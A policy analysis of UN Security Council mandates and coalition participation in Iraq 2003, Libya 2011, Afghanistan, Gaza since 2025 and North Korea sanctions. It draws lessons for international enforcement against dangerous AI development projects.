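The study does not show what effect the mandate had. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger tested free riding, threat, dependence, domestic constraints and bargaining inside governments, but not authorisation. All six countries also acted under the same resolution, so we can find its effect only by comparing them with a case that had no resolution.

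### Resolution 1441 and the failed second resolution

The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. Inspectors left in 1998 after years of obstruction. In 2002 President George W. Bush demanded that Iraq prove it had disarmed.

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to declare its programmes and had to give inspectors immediate access to any site. False declarations combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach, and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

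Resolution 1441 did not contain the phrase "all necessary means". The American and British ambassadors told the Council that it had no automatic trigger for war, and France, Russia and China said the same in a joint statement. But it also did not require the Council to vote again. All fifteen members could vote for it largely because each side could read it as supporting its own position.

To justify the 2003 invasion, Washington and London argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended Resolution 678, and that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire revived the resolution's permission to use force. Most of the Security Council's other members thought that only the Council could decide this. The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that there was a reasonable case for the revival argument but that a new resolution was the safest legal course. Ten days later he publicly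 endorsed the argument without expressing those doubts. States asked to approve an open-ended mandate against AI projects would have good reason to remember that, on this argument, a permission written to free Kuwait could still be used twelve years later.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, told the Council in January that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament. By 14 February his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and found only a few empty chemical munitions, though large quantities of old material remained unaccounted for. On 7 March he reported that Iraq was cooperating more actively and destroying banned missiles. He thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency,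 told the same meeting that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries.

Between these reports, on 5 February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell made the American case to the Council. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim about the laboratories relied heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence was handling him, and American analysts had never questioned him themselves. The defector later admitted he had made the story up.

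Governments' responses to Powell's case largely followed positions they already held. Ten governments in central and eastern Europe, most of them waiting to join NATO, endorsed it the same day. France's foreign minister proposed tripling the number of inspectors. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told a conference in Munich three days later, "Excuse me, I am not convinced."

The United States, Britain and Spain failed to secure a second resolution. Their draft of 24 February declared that Iraq had missed its final opportunity, and a later version set a deadline of 17 March. Only Bulgaria clearly supported them. France, Germany, Russia, China and Syria were opposed, so the sponsors needed five of the six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. On 10 March President Chirac announced that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. On 17 March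 the sponsors abandoned the draft without a vote. The war began on 20 March, 132 days after Resolution 1441.

The British government blamed the French veto, but the draft almost certainly lacked the nine votes it needed anyway. The government's own inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by going to war without majority support.

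### The governments that refused

The refusals had different causes, which becomes important when we ask what a mandate would have changed.

On 17 March 2003 Prime Minister Jean Chrétien told parliament that Canada would not take part without a new Council resolution. But Canadian warships stayed in the Gulf region on a separate counter-terrorism mission, and Canadian officers on exchange remained with American and British units. The American ambassador said Canada was indirectly giving more help than most countries that officially supported the war.

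Germany would have stayed out with or without a mandate. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had campaigned for re-election in 2002 on a promise not to send troops, and later ruled out voting for a resolution approving war. His government still let American forces use their German bases and airspace, and German soldiers guarded the bases.

France's position was less fixed. A French general reportedly discussed a possible contribution with American planners in December 2002. But by March, Chirac was arguing that inspections were working and that nothing yet justified a war.

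Chile and Mexico had the most to lose for their size. Both held elected Council seats. Chile was waiting for a trade agreement with the United States, and Mexico sent most of its exports there and wanted an agreement on migration. Neither would support the draft. Chile tried to broker a later deadline, but the United States rejected it. The Observer published a leaked memo in which American officials requested more eavesdropping on the undecided delegations, and the leak did not help the sponsors. The United States still signed the trade agreement with Chile, but in Miami and without the White House ceremony it had given Singapore a month earlier.

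The United States assembled twelve Security Council votes in 1990 but could not assemble nine in 2003, even though it had more economic power and several poor countries to persuade. This suggests that Council votes are not simply for sale. Aid and pressure may persuade a government that is nearly willing, but they are much less effective when its public is strongly opposed and it can let other powerful states lead the resistance.

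### Three votes short in Turkey

Turkey had been a valuable partner in the 1991 war. According to the Heritage Foundation, Turkey kept 100,000 troops on the Iraqi border, which tied down an estimated 120,000 Iraqi soldiers, and let American aircraft bomb Iraq from its bases. In 2003 the United States wanted much more. It planned to send the 4th Infantry Division across Turkey to attack Iraq from the north while the main force advanced from Kuwait.

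Turkish negotiators bargained hard. Many Turks believed that their country had lost tens of billions of dollars in trade after 1990 and that its allies had never compensated it for the loss. The two governments settled on about $6 billion in grants, part of which Turkey could convert into as much as $24 billion in loans. Turkey also feared that a war would produce an independent Kurdish state in northern Iraq, and wanted its own troops there to prevent one.

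The motion before the Turkish parliament on 1 March 2003 would have admitted up to 62,000 American troops, 255 aircraft and 65 helicopters for six months. Polls showed overwhelming public opposition. The governing Justice and Development Party held a large majority but let its members vote freely, and the powerful National Security Council had declined the day before to recommend approval. Article 92 of the constitution allows parliament to approve such deployments only in cases that are legitimate under international law, and President Ahmet Necdet Sezer held that this required another UN resolution.

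The motion received 264 votes in favour and 250 against, with 19 abstentions. Its supporters thought at first that they had won. But the constitution required a majority of the members present, which was 267 of 533, so the motion failed by three votes.

The division's equipment was waiting on dozens of ships off the Turkish coast. The ships had to sail through the Suez Canal to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen on 9 April. In its place, about 1,000 American paratroopers dropped into northern Iraq on 26 March and joined special forces and Kurdish fighters already there. American commanders argued that the waiting ships had at least kept Iraqi divisions in the north uncertain about American plans. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later claimed that an attack from the north would have weakened the insurgency, because fewer of Saddam's supporters would have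 escaped. Nobody can test that claim, and it shifts blame away from the planning of the occupation.

Turkey's refusal hindered the coalition but did not stop it, because the coalition could enter Iraq through Kuwait instead, and it took Baghdad in three weeks. If the sole supplier of a chip-making machine refused to join enforcement against dangerous AI development, a coalition would have no such alternative.

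The offer of money almost secured Turkey's consent to the deployment. It persuaded the government to propose the deployment, which most Turks opposed, and 264 members of parliament to vote for it. The haggling may also have lost votes, because it let opponents portray the war as something Turkey was being paid to accept. On 20 March parliament did approve a much smaller request, for American overflights.

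### What the coalition of 2003 supplied

By late March 2003, the White House listed 49 countries as supporters, including the United States. About as many had contributed in some way in 1991, but the two groups' contributions were very different.

| Country | Contribution to the invasion |
| --- | --- |
| United States | The great majority of troops, aircraft and ships |
| United Kingdom | About 46,000 personnel |
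| Australia | About 2,000 personnel, with fighter aircraft, special forces and ships |
| Poland | About 200 personnel, mainly special forces |
| Denmark | A submarine and a small warship |
| Czech Republic and Slovakia | Specialists in Kuwait to deal with chemical or biological attacks |
| Kuwait | The territory from which the main force attacked |
| Bulgaria and Romania | Airfields |

Others gave political support, overflight rights or promises of help after the war. At least six countries on the list had no armed forces: Costa Rica, Iceland, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Palau and the Solomon Islands. The prime minister of the Solomon Islands said he was unaware that his country had joined. Costa Rica's constitutional court ruled in 2004 that its inclusion was unlawful, and the government asked Washington to remove the country from the list.

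The list also omitted important helpers. The Americans directed the air war from a base in Saudi Arabia and had their forward headquarters in Qatar, but neither government wanted to appear as a supporter. A count of public endorsements therefore exaggerated some contributions and hid others. A count of signatures would be misleading in the same way for a future action against an AI project.

Even close partners limited what they would do. Weitsman describes how 14 Australian pilots called off 40 bombing missions because they doubted that the targets were valid or feared too many civilian deaths. They were following Australian rules of engagement, and nobody reprimanded them.

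The 2003 war had no equivalent of the $53.7 billion that allies contributed in 1991. The United States paid for most of the war and covered transport and supplies for many of the smaller contingents in the occupation. Some contingents also left early. Spain withdrew its 1,300 troops in 2004, after bombings in Madrid and the election of a government that had promised to bring them home unless the UN took charge. The Philippines left a few months later to save the life of a Filipino hostage.

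### How much did the mandate matter?

If only authorisation had changed between the wars, the comparison would be easy. In fact nearly all the conditions for joining changed together.

| Condition | 1990–91 | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on the threat | Iraq had annexed a UN member | Many suspected hidden weapons, but disagreed about the urgency |
| Evidence | A visible occupation | Secret intelligence, with inspections unfinished |
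| Authorisation | Resolution 678 | A disputed claim that 678 had revived |
| Limits on the task | Free Kuwait | Remove the government and occupy Iraq |
| Consultation | Several Western and Arab partners helped plan the war | Mainly Britain and Australia |
| Side payments | Debt relief and aid, mostly accepted | A large offer that Turkey's parliament rejected |
| Exposure to retaliation | Missiles, terrorism and lost trade | Terrorism, lost trade and, for Turkey, Kurdish independence |
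| Same rule for the leaders | A ban on conquest that binds every state | Disarmament enforced by states with nuclear weapons |

The mandate also resulted partly from the other conditions. The Council could agree in 1990 because the invasion was clear and the aim was limited.

Individual countries' decisions are more informative than the totals. Canada's stated condition is good evidence that a mandate would have brought in at least one ally. In Turkey, the vote would have passed if three members of parliament had changed their minds, and a resolution would have answered the president's legal objection. But with a margin so small, a better aid offer, a firmer party line or a recommendation from the generals might also have changed the result. Germany is evidence against a mandate making a difference, since its government had promised to stay out with or without one. Britain, Australia and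 Poland fought without a new resolution, so close allies may not need one.

Events after the invasion give a second test. On 16 October 2003 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1511, which authorised a multinational force in Iraq. France, Germany and Russia voted for it but announced that they would send no troops. India had refused in July to provide a division, indicating that it might reconsider if there was an explicit UN mandate, but it still did not send a division after the resolution passed. This shows that governments can cite a missing mandate when they have other reasons to refuse. It does not prove that the same authorisation would have been useless in March, because by October joining meant helping to police a violent occupation.

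Evidence clearly mattered, though the refusing governments did not think Iraq was innocent. Chirac told Time magazine in February 2003 that Iraq probably had some banned weapons, though not nuclear ones, and Blix suspected as much. The argument was over whether the danger was urgent enough to stop inspections that seemed to be making progress. Governments would face the same argument over a hidden AI project if inspectors had gained access and were asking for another three months.

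The aim of the war also affected whether states took part. President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their memoir, *A World Transformed*, that they did not march on Baghdad in 1991 because they believed the coalition would have collapsed at once, with its Arab members leaving first. The evidence and the resolution would have been the same, and only the task would have grown. They were defending a controversial decision, so they may have overstated the risk. But Syria's insistence on a defensive role and French unease about carrying the war into Iraq support their account.

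The mandate probably mattered to undecided governments, and less to close allies or firm opponents. It cannot by itself explain most of the gap in support between the two wars. A Council vote to invade Iraq in 2003 might have brought in Canada and perhaps Turkey, but it is hard to imagine Egypt and Syria sending divisions to overthrow an Arab government, or Japan and Germany paying $16 billion toward the war.

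### The missing weapons and the loss of trust

After the invasion, more than a thousand specialists in the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. Their final report, which Charles Duelfer oversaw, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. It also judged that Saddam had hoped to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, and that he had kept his record ambiguous partly to deter Iran.

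An American presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts began by assuming that Iraq was hiding something, then treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Several reports that seemed independent came from the same weak sources. The UN inspectors came closer to the truth because they could visit the sites. Analysts would be prone to similar errors when judging an AI project, because a data centre used for dangerous development looks much the same from above as one used for harmless work.

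The effect on trust was visible ten years later. In August 2013 the British government asked parliament to support military action against Syria over a chemical attack near Damascus, and published a supporting intelligence assessment. The House of Commons rejected the motion by 285 to 272. Prime Minister David Cameron told members that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. War-weariness and doubts about what a strike would achieve also contributed to the defeat. UN inspectors later confirmed large-scale use of the nerve agent sarin.

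In early 2022 the United States publicly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Reporters brought up Iraq, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged in the Security Council that earlier American intelligence had proved wrong. French and German officials had seen the same Russian troops near the border but doubted that President Putin would order a full invasion, chiefly because they thought it would do Russia too much harm. Russia invaded on 24 February, one week after Blinken spoke.

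## Libya in 2011 and Gaza since 2025, where states limited the task

A Security Council mandate does not oblige states to do everything it permits, and governments often disagree about what it means. NATO read its 2011 mandate for Libya so broadly that several governments that had let it pass felt deceived. In Afghanistan, many NATO members did much less than their mandate allowed. Governments asked to send troops to Gaza since 2025 have tried to settle in advance the limits on what their troops would do, and a year after the Council voted, no troops had arrived.

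### What the Council permitted in Libya

Protests against Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, began in February 2011. He used force against them, and they became an armed revolt centred on the eastern city of Benghazi. By mid-March his army was near Benghazi, and he had promised on television to hunt down his opponents house by house.

On 12 March the Arab League asked the Security Council for a no-fly zone. The request helped persuade the Obama administration, which did not want another Western war in an Arab country, and made it awkward for Russia and China to block a resolution. But it also rejected foreign intervention, so the League's members had not clearly agreed to a bombing campaign. Two days earlier, the African Union had opposed any military intervention.

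The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March by ten votes to none. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained, while South Africa voted in favour. The resolution banned flights over Libya and let states take "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack". It ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form" and set no end date.

Russia knew the wording was loose. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained at the meeting that the sponsors had not said who would enforce the resolution, under what rules of engagement, or within what limits.

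### From protecting civilians to removing Gaddafi

French aircraft struck Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi on 19 March and stopped their advance. The next day the Arab League's secretary-general, Amr Moussa, complained that the bombing went beyond what the League had asked for, though he soon softened his criticism. NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March.

In a joint article in April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy accepted that the mandate did not allow them to remove Gaddafi by force, but argued that NATO had to continue while he was in power because civilians would not be safe until he left. In practice this made his departure the condition for ending the war. NATO bombed command centres in Tripoli. France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains, and Qatar sent arms and, as its chief of staff later admitted, hundreds of soldiers. The rebels took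 Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of Sirte, and rebel fighters caught and killed him.

The coalition's legal case was stronger than its critics usually allow. The resolution allowed "all necessary measures" short of occupation to protect civilians, a broad mandate that did not forbid taking sides. Gaddafi's forces were still shelling the city of Misrata, and striking their headquarters and supply lines made the siege harder to sustain. The case is weaker for the final months, when NATO was helping rebels attack towns whose inhabitants supported Gaddafi. The coalition also showed little interest in a settlement. In April, Gaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, which the rebels rejected because it would have left him in place. The British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect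 civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change.

Russia, China, India and Brazil objected to the way NATO used the resolution. South Africa's objection is the most telling, because it had voted for the resolution. Its president, Jacob Zuma, accused NATO of abusing the resolution to pursue regime change. In November 2011 Brazil circulated a proposal, called "responsibility while protecting", for the Council to monitor more closely how states use such mandates.

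Some NATO members had limited their own part from the start. Dutch and Spanish aircraft patrolled but did not bomb ground targets. Germany withdrew its ships from the operation and its crews from NATO's radar planes. US Defence Secretary Robert Gates complained in June that every ally had voted for the mission but fewer than a third were willing to join the strikes.

### Did Libya cause the Syria vetoes?

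On 4 October 2011, while Syria's government was killing protesters, Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that condemned the violence and raised the possibility of sanctions. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from events in Libya. Many diplomats concluded that NATO had lost the Council's trust through its actions in Libya and that Syrians were suffering as a result.

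Russia would probably have vetoed anyway. Syria was an old ally that bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval facility at Tartus. Russia and China had also vetoed drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before Libya. Russia's later votes suggest that a loose mandate was not its main fear. Russia and China vetoed the draft of February 2012 even though it stated that nothing in it authorised force. Russia later blocked an extension of an inquiry into chemical attacks, which could not have been read as authorising force either.

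The other objectors, India and South Africa, voted for the February 2012 draft on Syria. South Africa abstained again in July, when a new draft threatened sanctions under Chapter VII. Careful wording could win back at least some of the governments that the Libyan intervention had alienated, but it did not change Russia's vote. China is harder to judge, but the Libyan precedent may have mattered more to it than to Russia because it had less at stake in Syria.

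The Libya intervention probably strengthened Russia's case for its vetoes and brought more states to its side, but it probably wasn't the main reason for them. The Council still authorised force elsewhere. Two weeks after Resolution 1973, it unanimously backed the use of force by UN peacekeepers to protect civilians in Côte d'Ivoire, and in December 2012 it unanimously authorised an African-led force in Mali, whose government had asked for help. The lasting damage was to the prospects for mandates against a government that had not consented, which is also the hardest case for enforcement against an AI project.

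### Caveats in Afghanistan

The UN Security Council authorized every contributor to the NATO-led force in Afghanistan to take "all necessary measures", but what they did under that mandate varied widely. Germany kept its troops mainly in the quieter north, and until 2009 they carried a card of rules that told them to shout a warning before firing in most situations. France confined most of its troops to the area around Kabul under President Chirac, but President Sarkozy then sent them to fight in the east. British, Canadian, Danish and Dutch soldiers fought in the dangerous south.

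David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman's *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014) explains these differences mainly by who makes the decision at home. A coalition government has to satisfy parties that dislike the mission, and it often does so by sending troops but restricting what they may do. Where a president or the leader of a single-party government decides, the restrictions depend more on that person, which is why French policy could change so much with an election. Denmark was an exception, with a coalition government and few restrictions. Auerswald and Saideman attribute this partly to ideology, since right-leaning coalitions tended to set looser limits.

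Besides imposing written caveats, governments controlled their contingents by capping their size, withholding equipment, choosing cautious commanders and requiring those commanders to call home before certain operations. A coalition commander could therefore be unable to use a contingent when he needed it, even if it had almost no formal caveats.

These limits caused resentment. In 2008 Canada, which was taking heavy casualties in Kandahar, said it would stay there only if another ally sent about 1,000 more troops. But the limits also kept countries in the force. Germany was one of the largest contributors, and its parliament would probably not have approved a deployment without restrictions. A leading power that rejects restricted contingents will often get no troops from the states offering them.

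### The Gaza mandate

The war between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, began with Hamas's attacks of October 2023. President Trump's twenty-point plan brought a ceasefire in October 2025 and provided for an International Stabilization Force. Egypt, Qatar, Jordan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Turkey offered troops on the condition that the UN Security Council authorised the force, according to The National (2025).

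The UN Security Council authorised a force for Gaza on 17 November 2025, when it adopted Resolution 2803 by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. EBU Spotlight's *UN Security Council backs Trump's plan for 'New Gaza'* reproduces the text. The resolution lets the force use "all necessary measures" under the guidance of the Board of Peace, a new body chaired by Trump. The force is to help secure the borders, protect civilians, train Palestinian police and ensure "the process of demilitarizing the Gaza Strip". It may also take on "such additional tasks as may be necessary" to support the plan. The authorisation runs until 31 December 2027, and the Board must report to the Council every six months.

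Russia and China raised complaints similar to those of 2011. In the record of the UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025), China's ambassador objected that the United States had rushed the vote and given almost no detail about the structure or terms of the force. Russia's ambassador warned that the power to disarm groups by force could make the troops a party to the conflict, and said that as far as he knew, no potential contributor had agreed to this. Both countries abstained rather than veto the text, citing support for it from Arab and Muslim governments and the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. This regional support had made a veto awkward, as the Arab League's request had over Libya.

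### Who would disarm Hamas?

Russia's remark about the contributors proved largely right. Pakistan had voted for the resolution, but within days its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, ruled out disarming Hamas. "Our job is peacekeeping, not peace enforcement," he said, according to Dawn's *Deputy PM insists Pakistan ready to send troops to Gaza peace force*. Egypt's foreign minister drew the same distinction in December 2025. Turkey's foreign minister wanted the troops to patrol a border zone between Hamas and the Israeli army, according to Michigan Public's *Could international troops be sent to Gaza?* (2025), though Israel opposed a Turkish contingent.

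Azerbaijan refused outright to contribute. The American ambassador had named it as a contributor in the Council, but President Ilham Aliyev called claims that his country had consented "false", according to JNS. He had sent Washington more than twenty questions about the force and received no clarification of its mandate. Hostility to the United States or Israel does not explain the decision, since Azerbaijan has close relations with both. A Foreign Ministry source had earlier told Bagirova (2025) that Azerbaijan would not endanger its troops while the fighting continued.

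Indonesia made the largest offer and attached the most detailed caveats. President Prabowo Subianto first pledged more than 20,000 troops, and American planners later assumed about 8,000. In February 2026 the foreign ministry announced that its soldiers would take no part in combat or demilitarisation. Bernama's *ISF Participation In Gaza Under National Control, Non-combat* (2026) reports that Indonesia also required the consent of the Palestinian authority and promised to leave if the force departed from these limits. The army expected to have 1,000 people ready by April and the rest by June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In March, during the US and Israeli conflict with Iran, Indonesia suspended its deliberations. They were still on hold in August, when The Star's *Pause on peacekeeping force* (2026) described a new agreement on Hamas's weapons. Trump called the agreement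 "complete disarmament", but Hamas avoided the word and insisted that Israel withdraw first.

Israel, whose army controls about two-thirds of Gaza, then set its own limit on the task. On 29 November 2026 its cabinet approved a small pilot deployment. JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops* quotes the Israeli foreign ministry as saying the deployment had "one defined mission: disarming Hamas". The three versions of the task compare as follows.

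| Task | Resolution 2803 | Indonesia's caveats | Israel's approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disarming Hamas | Included | Excluded | The only mission |
| Protecting civilians | Included | Included | Left out |
| Training Palestinian police | Included | Included | Left out |
| Securing borders | Included | Not mentioned | Left out |

Indonesia and Israel had each accepted part of the mandate, but the parts did not overlap. On 2 December Indonesia's foreign minister repeated that his country was committed to the mission but was waiting for details, according to AsiaOne's *Indonesia awaits clarity after Israel approves limited Gaza force mission, minister says* (2026).

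The force's American commander, Major-General Jasper Jeffers, announced the next day that up to 500 troops would enter Rafah, which the Israeli military controls, within 60 days and start by securing roads and bases. He did not explain how or when anyone would disarm Hamas, according to The Straits Times' *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*. The United States is not sending its own troops into Gaza. Planners had envisaged a force of about 20,000 people in all.

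By then only Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had formally agreed to contribute, and none of them was among the six governments that had asked for authorisation. Egypt and Jordan had sent staff officers, and Indonesia still held the deputy commander's post. World Israel News' *US-backed int'l Gaza force to include Moroccan, European, African troops* (2026) cites Israeli press reports that Uganda and Burundi would also take part. The six may have needed the Council vote, but it was not enough, because they also wanted to know whom their soldiers might have to fight.

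### Writing limits into a mandate

Governments that fear an open-ended commitment can ask for limits in the text. Each limit makes it easier to join but also gives the target something to exploit.

Resolution 1973 named the people to be protected and left the coalition to decide whom to attack, which allowed it to expand its targets from the tanks outside Benghazi to the whole government. A resolution against an AI project could instead name its target, such as a company, a data centre or a particular training run. That would reassure governments that feared a wider campaign, but the operators might move the work to a site the resolution did not cover, and the coalition would need another vote to follow them.

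A mandate that lists the permitted acts is stricter than one that permits all necessary measures. In October 2015 the Council let states inspect and seize boats suspected of smuggling migrants from Libya, but only on the high seas and for one year. Fourteen members, including Russia and China, voted in favor, and Venezuela abstained. Four years after the quarrel over Resolution 1973, the Council could still agree on coercion off the same coast, although it helped that smugglers had no allies among the members. The limits made the operation less effective. European ships could not pursue smugglers into Libyan waters, and when they destroyed wooden boats the smugglers switched to cheap inflatable ones, as a committee of the British House of Lords found in 2016.

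Reporting duties take the least time, which may be why leading powers readily agree to them. Pakistan got the reporting clause it requested in Resolution 2803, but not the clearer definition of the force's task that it also wanted. Reports let other governments notice when a mission is changing, but cannot stop the change. Resolution 1973 also required states to report. The Board of Peace writes the reports on its own work. Reports from an independent monitor would be more convincing, though detailed reports on an AI project could show its operators which sites the coalition had found.

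An expiry date is the strongest protection because the coalition must win a new vote to continue, but it also gives the target a date to hold out for. If Resolution 1973 had lasted 90 days, it would have expired on 15 June 2011, two months before the rebels entered Tripoli, and Russia would very likely have refused to renew it. NATO authorized its own operation for 90 days at a time. Its members renewed it twice, and Norway withdrew its aircraft in August.

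In Gaza the authorised period began with the vote, and almost half of it had passed when Jeffers announced the first deployment. If those troops arrive on the last day he allowed for, they will have eleven months left. Starting the period at the first deployment would avoid losing this time, but it would also let the coalition set the mandate's end date by choosing when to deploy.

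## North Korea and the interdiction of weapons shipments

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date and still bind every UN member. However, the Council last agreed to tighten them in December 2017, and Russia shut down the UN's monitoring of them in 2024. Since then, groups of willing states have published evidence of violations, watched ships near North Korea and imposed their own sanctions. Many of the same states had already agreed in 2003, without a Council mandate, to help each other interdict weapons shipments (stop and search them in transit).

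### Ten resolutions in eleven years

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and five days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. The resolution banned the supply of heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods, and froze the assets of people connected with the weapons programmes.

China and Russia both voted for Resolution 1718 but expressed reservations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006). China's ambassador condemned the test but said his country did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo. Russia's ambassador insisted that the sanctions should end once North Korea complied. The resolution was limited to measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, so it did not authorise force. According to Paulus and Müller's *Security Council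 Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* (2006), the United States had wanted states to be able to inspect a ship without the consent of its flag state, the country where it is registered. The adopted text only called on states to inspect cargo as far as their own laws and international law allowed.

Argentina also voted for the sanctions, then limited its compliance at the same meeting by saying that it did not intend to legislate on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

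The Council passed ten sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017, in response to six nuclear tests and many missile launches. The early ones mostly concerned weapons and the people who made or bought them. From 2016 the Council targeted the whole economy, including exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. In September 2017 the United States circulated a draft that would have gone further and cut off North Korea's oil. It backed down when it faced a double veto, according to ECFR's *Trump Administration Pulls Back from Aggressive U.N. Resolution on North Korea*. The advocacy group Human Rights Voices compared the draft with the adopted text, Resolution 2375, and these were the main differences.

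| Subject | American draft | Resolution 2375 as adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crude oil | No sales to North Korea | Sales could continue at the previous year's level |
| Ships on the high seas | States could board listed ships by force | States could board only with the flag state's consent |
| Frozen assets | Those of Kim Jong Un, his party and the government | Those of one official and three party or military bodies |
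| Workers abroad | No new permits, and expulsion of workers who sent money to the government | No new permits, but workers with existing contracts could stay |

Resolution 2397 followed in December 2017, after North Korea launched an intercontinental missile. It cut the yearly limit on refined oil from two million barrels to 500,000 and capped crude oil at four million, roughly what North Korea was already getting. Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017), written on the day of the vote, describes the oil limits as a compromise with China, which also objected to adding more senior officials to the sanctions list. The United States again left out boarding ships on the high seas. The adopted text gave countries 24 months to send North Korean workers home, up from 12 in the US draft.

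China and Russia had their own reasons to vote yes. Neither wanted a nuclear-armed North Korea, and both had reason to think Washington would impose its own sanctions whatever they did. Russia's ambassador had complained about such unilateral measures in 2006. By negotiating, they could remove the parts of the text most likely to cause a clash at sea or the collapse of a neighbouring government. Unanimity therefore meant leaving out the measures with the best chance of forcing North Korea to change course.

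### Who complied

Even the weakened measures depended on governments that gained little from enforcing them. In its last report, the UN's Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions, listed 18 states whose own trade records showed apparently banned trade with North Korea. Only five replied to the panel's questions, according to The Diplomat's *Can the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Tackle North Korea’s Sanctions Evasion?* (2024). Four blamed errors in the data, and the fifth claimed a humanitarian exemption. Some of the records may have been wrong, since customs officers do confuse North and South Korea, but the 13 states that did not reply left it unclear whether theirs were.

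China and Russia matter far more than the other states because they are North Korea's neighbours and main trading partners. Every country should have sent its North Korean workers home by 2019, but China still hosted an estimated 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. The figures come from *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven states formed after the panel closed.

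In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened the sanctions again. By then several countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and New Zealand, were sending ships or aircraft to help the United States watch for tankers that passed oil to North Korean vessels at sea. The crews could photograph a transfer, but under Resolution 2375 they needed the flag state's consent to board. The work carried some risk. In May 2024 a Chinese fighter released flares in front of an Australian navy helicopter that was taking part.

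None of this stopped the weapons programme. In April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads, as Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes. The sanctions may have made the programme slower or more expensive, but nobody knows how large the arsenal would be without them.

### The veto of March 2024

The Council had to renew the Panel of Experts' mandate every year, so Russia could end the panel with a veto, which it could not do to the sanctions themselves. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour. Those thirteen included Algeria, Guyana and Sierra Leone, so support for the panel went well beyond America's allies. The panel closed on 30 April.

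Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions were outdated, that they hurt ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel had become a tool of the West. Not all of these complaints were new, as Russia had objected to indefinite sanctions since 2006. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* also reports the South Korean ambassador's account that, during the bargaining, Russia had asked for the entire sanctions regime to expire after a year unless the Council renewed it. That would have let Russia end the sanctions as easily as it ended the panel.

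The timing of the veto suggests a more immediate motive. North Korea had been sending Russia ammunition for the war in Ukraine since September 2023, and the panel had begun to investigate. The South Korean ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". In the panel's last month, three of its experts went to Ukraine, examined the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv, and concluded that it was North Korean.

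Russia could not have closed the panel alone if the panel's mandate, like the sanctions, had no end date. States drafting a mandate for AI inspections could make it last as long as the prohibitions the inspectors check, though Russia and China might not have agreed to that for North Korea when the Council created the panel in 2009.

### Monitoring without a mandate

*50 nations stress need for North Korea sanctions monitoring* (NK News, 2024) reports that fifty states called for monitoring to continue when the UN panel on North Korea sanctions closed. In October 2024, eleven of them announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the monitoring: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The MSMT has published three reports.

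| Date | Subject | Main estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Military trade with Russia | In 2024 North Korea sent as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets, at least 100 ballistic missiles and over 11,000 troops |
| October 2025 | Cyber theft and remote IT workers | North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency from January to September 2025 |
| September 2026 | Workers abroad | Between 35,600 and 101,280 people in at least 17 countries earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025 |

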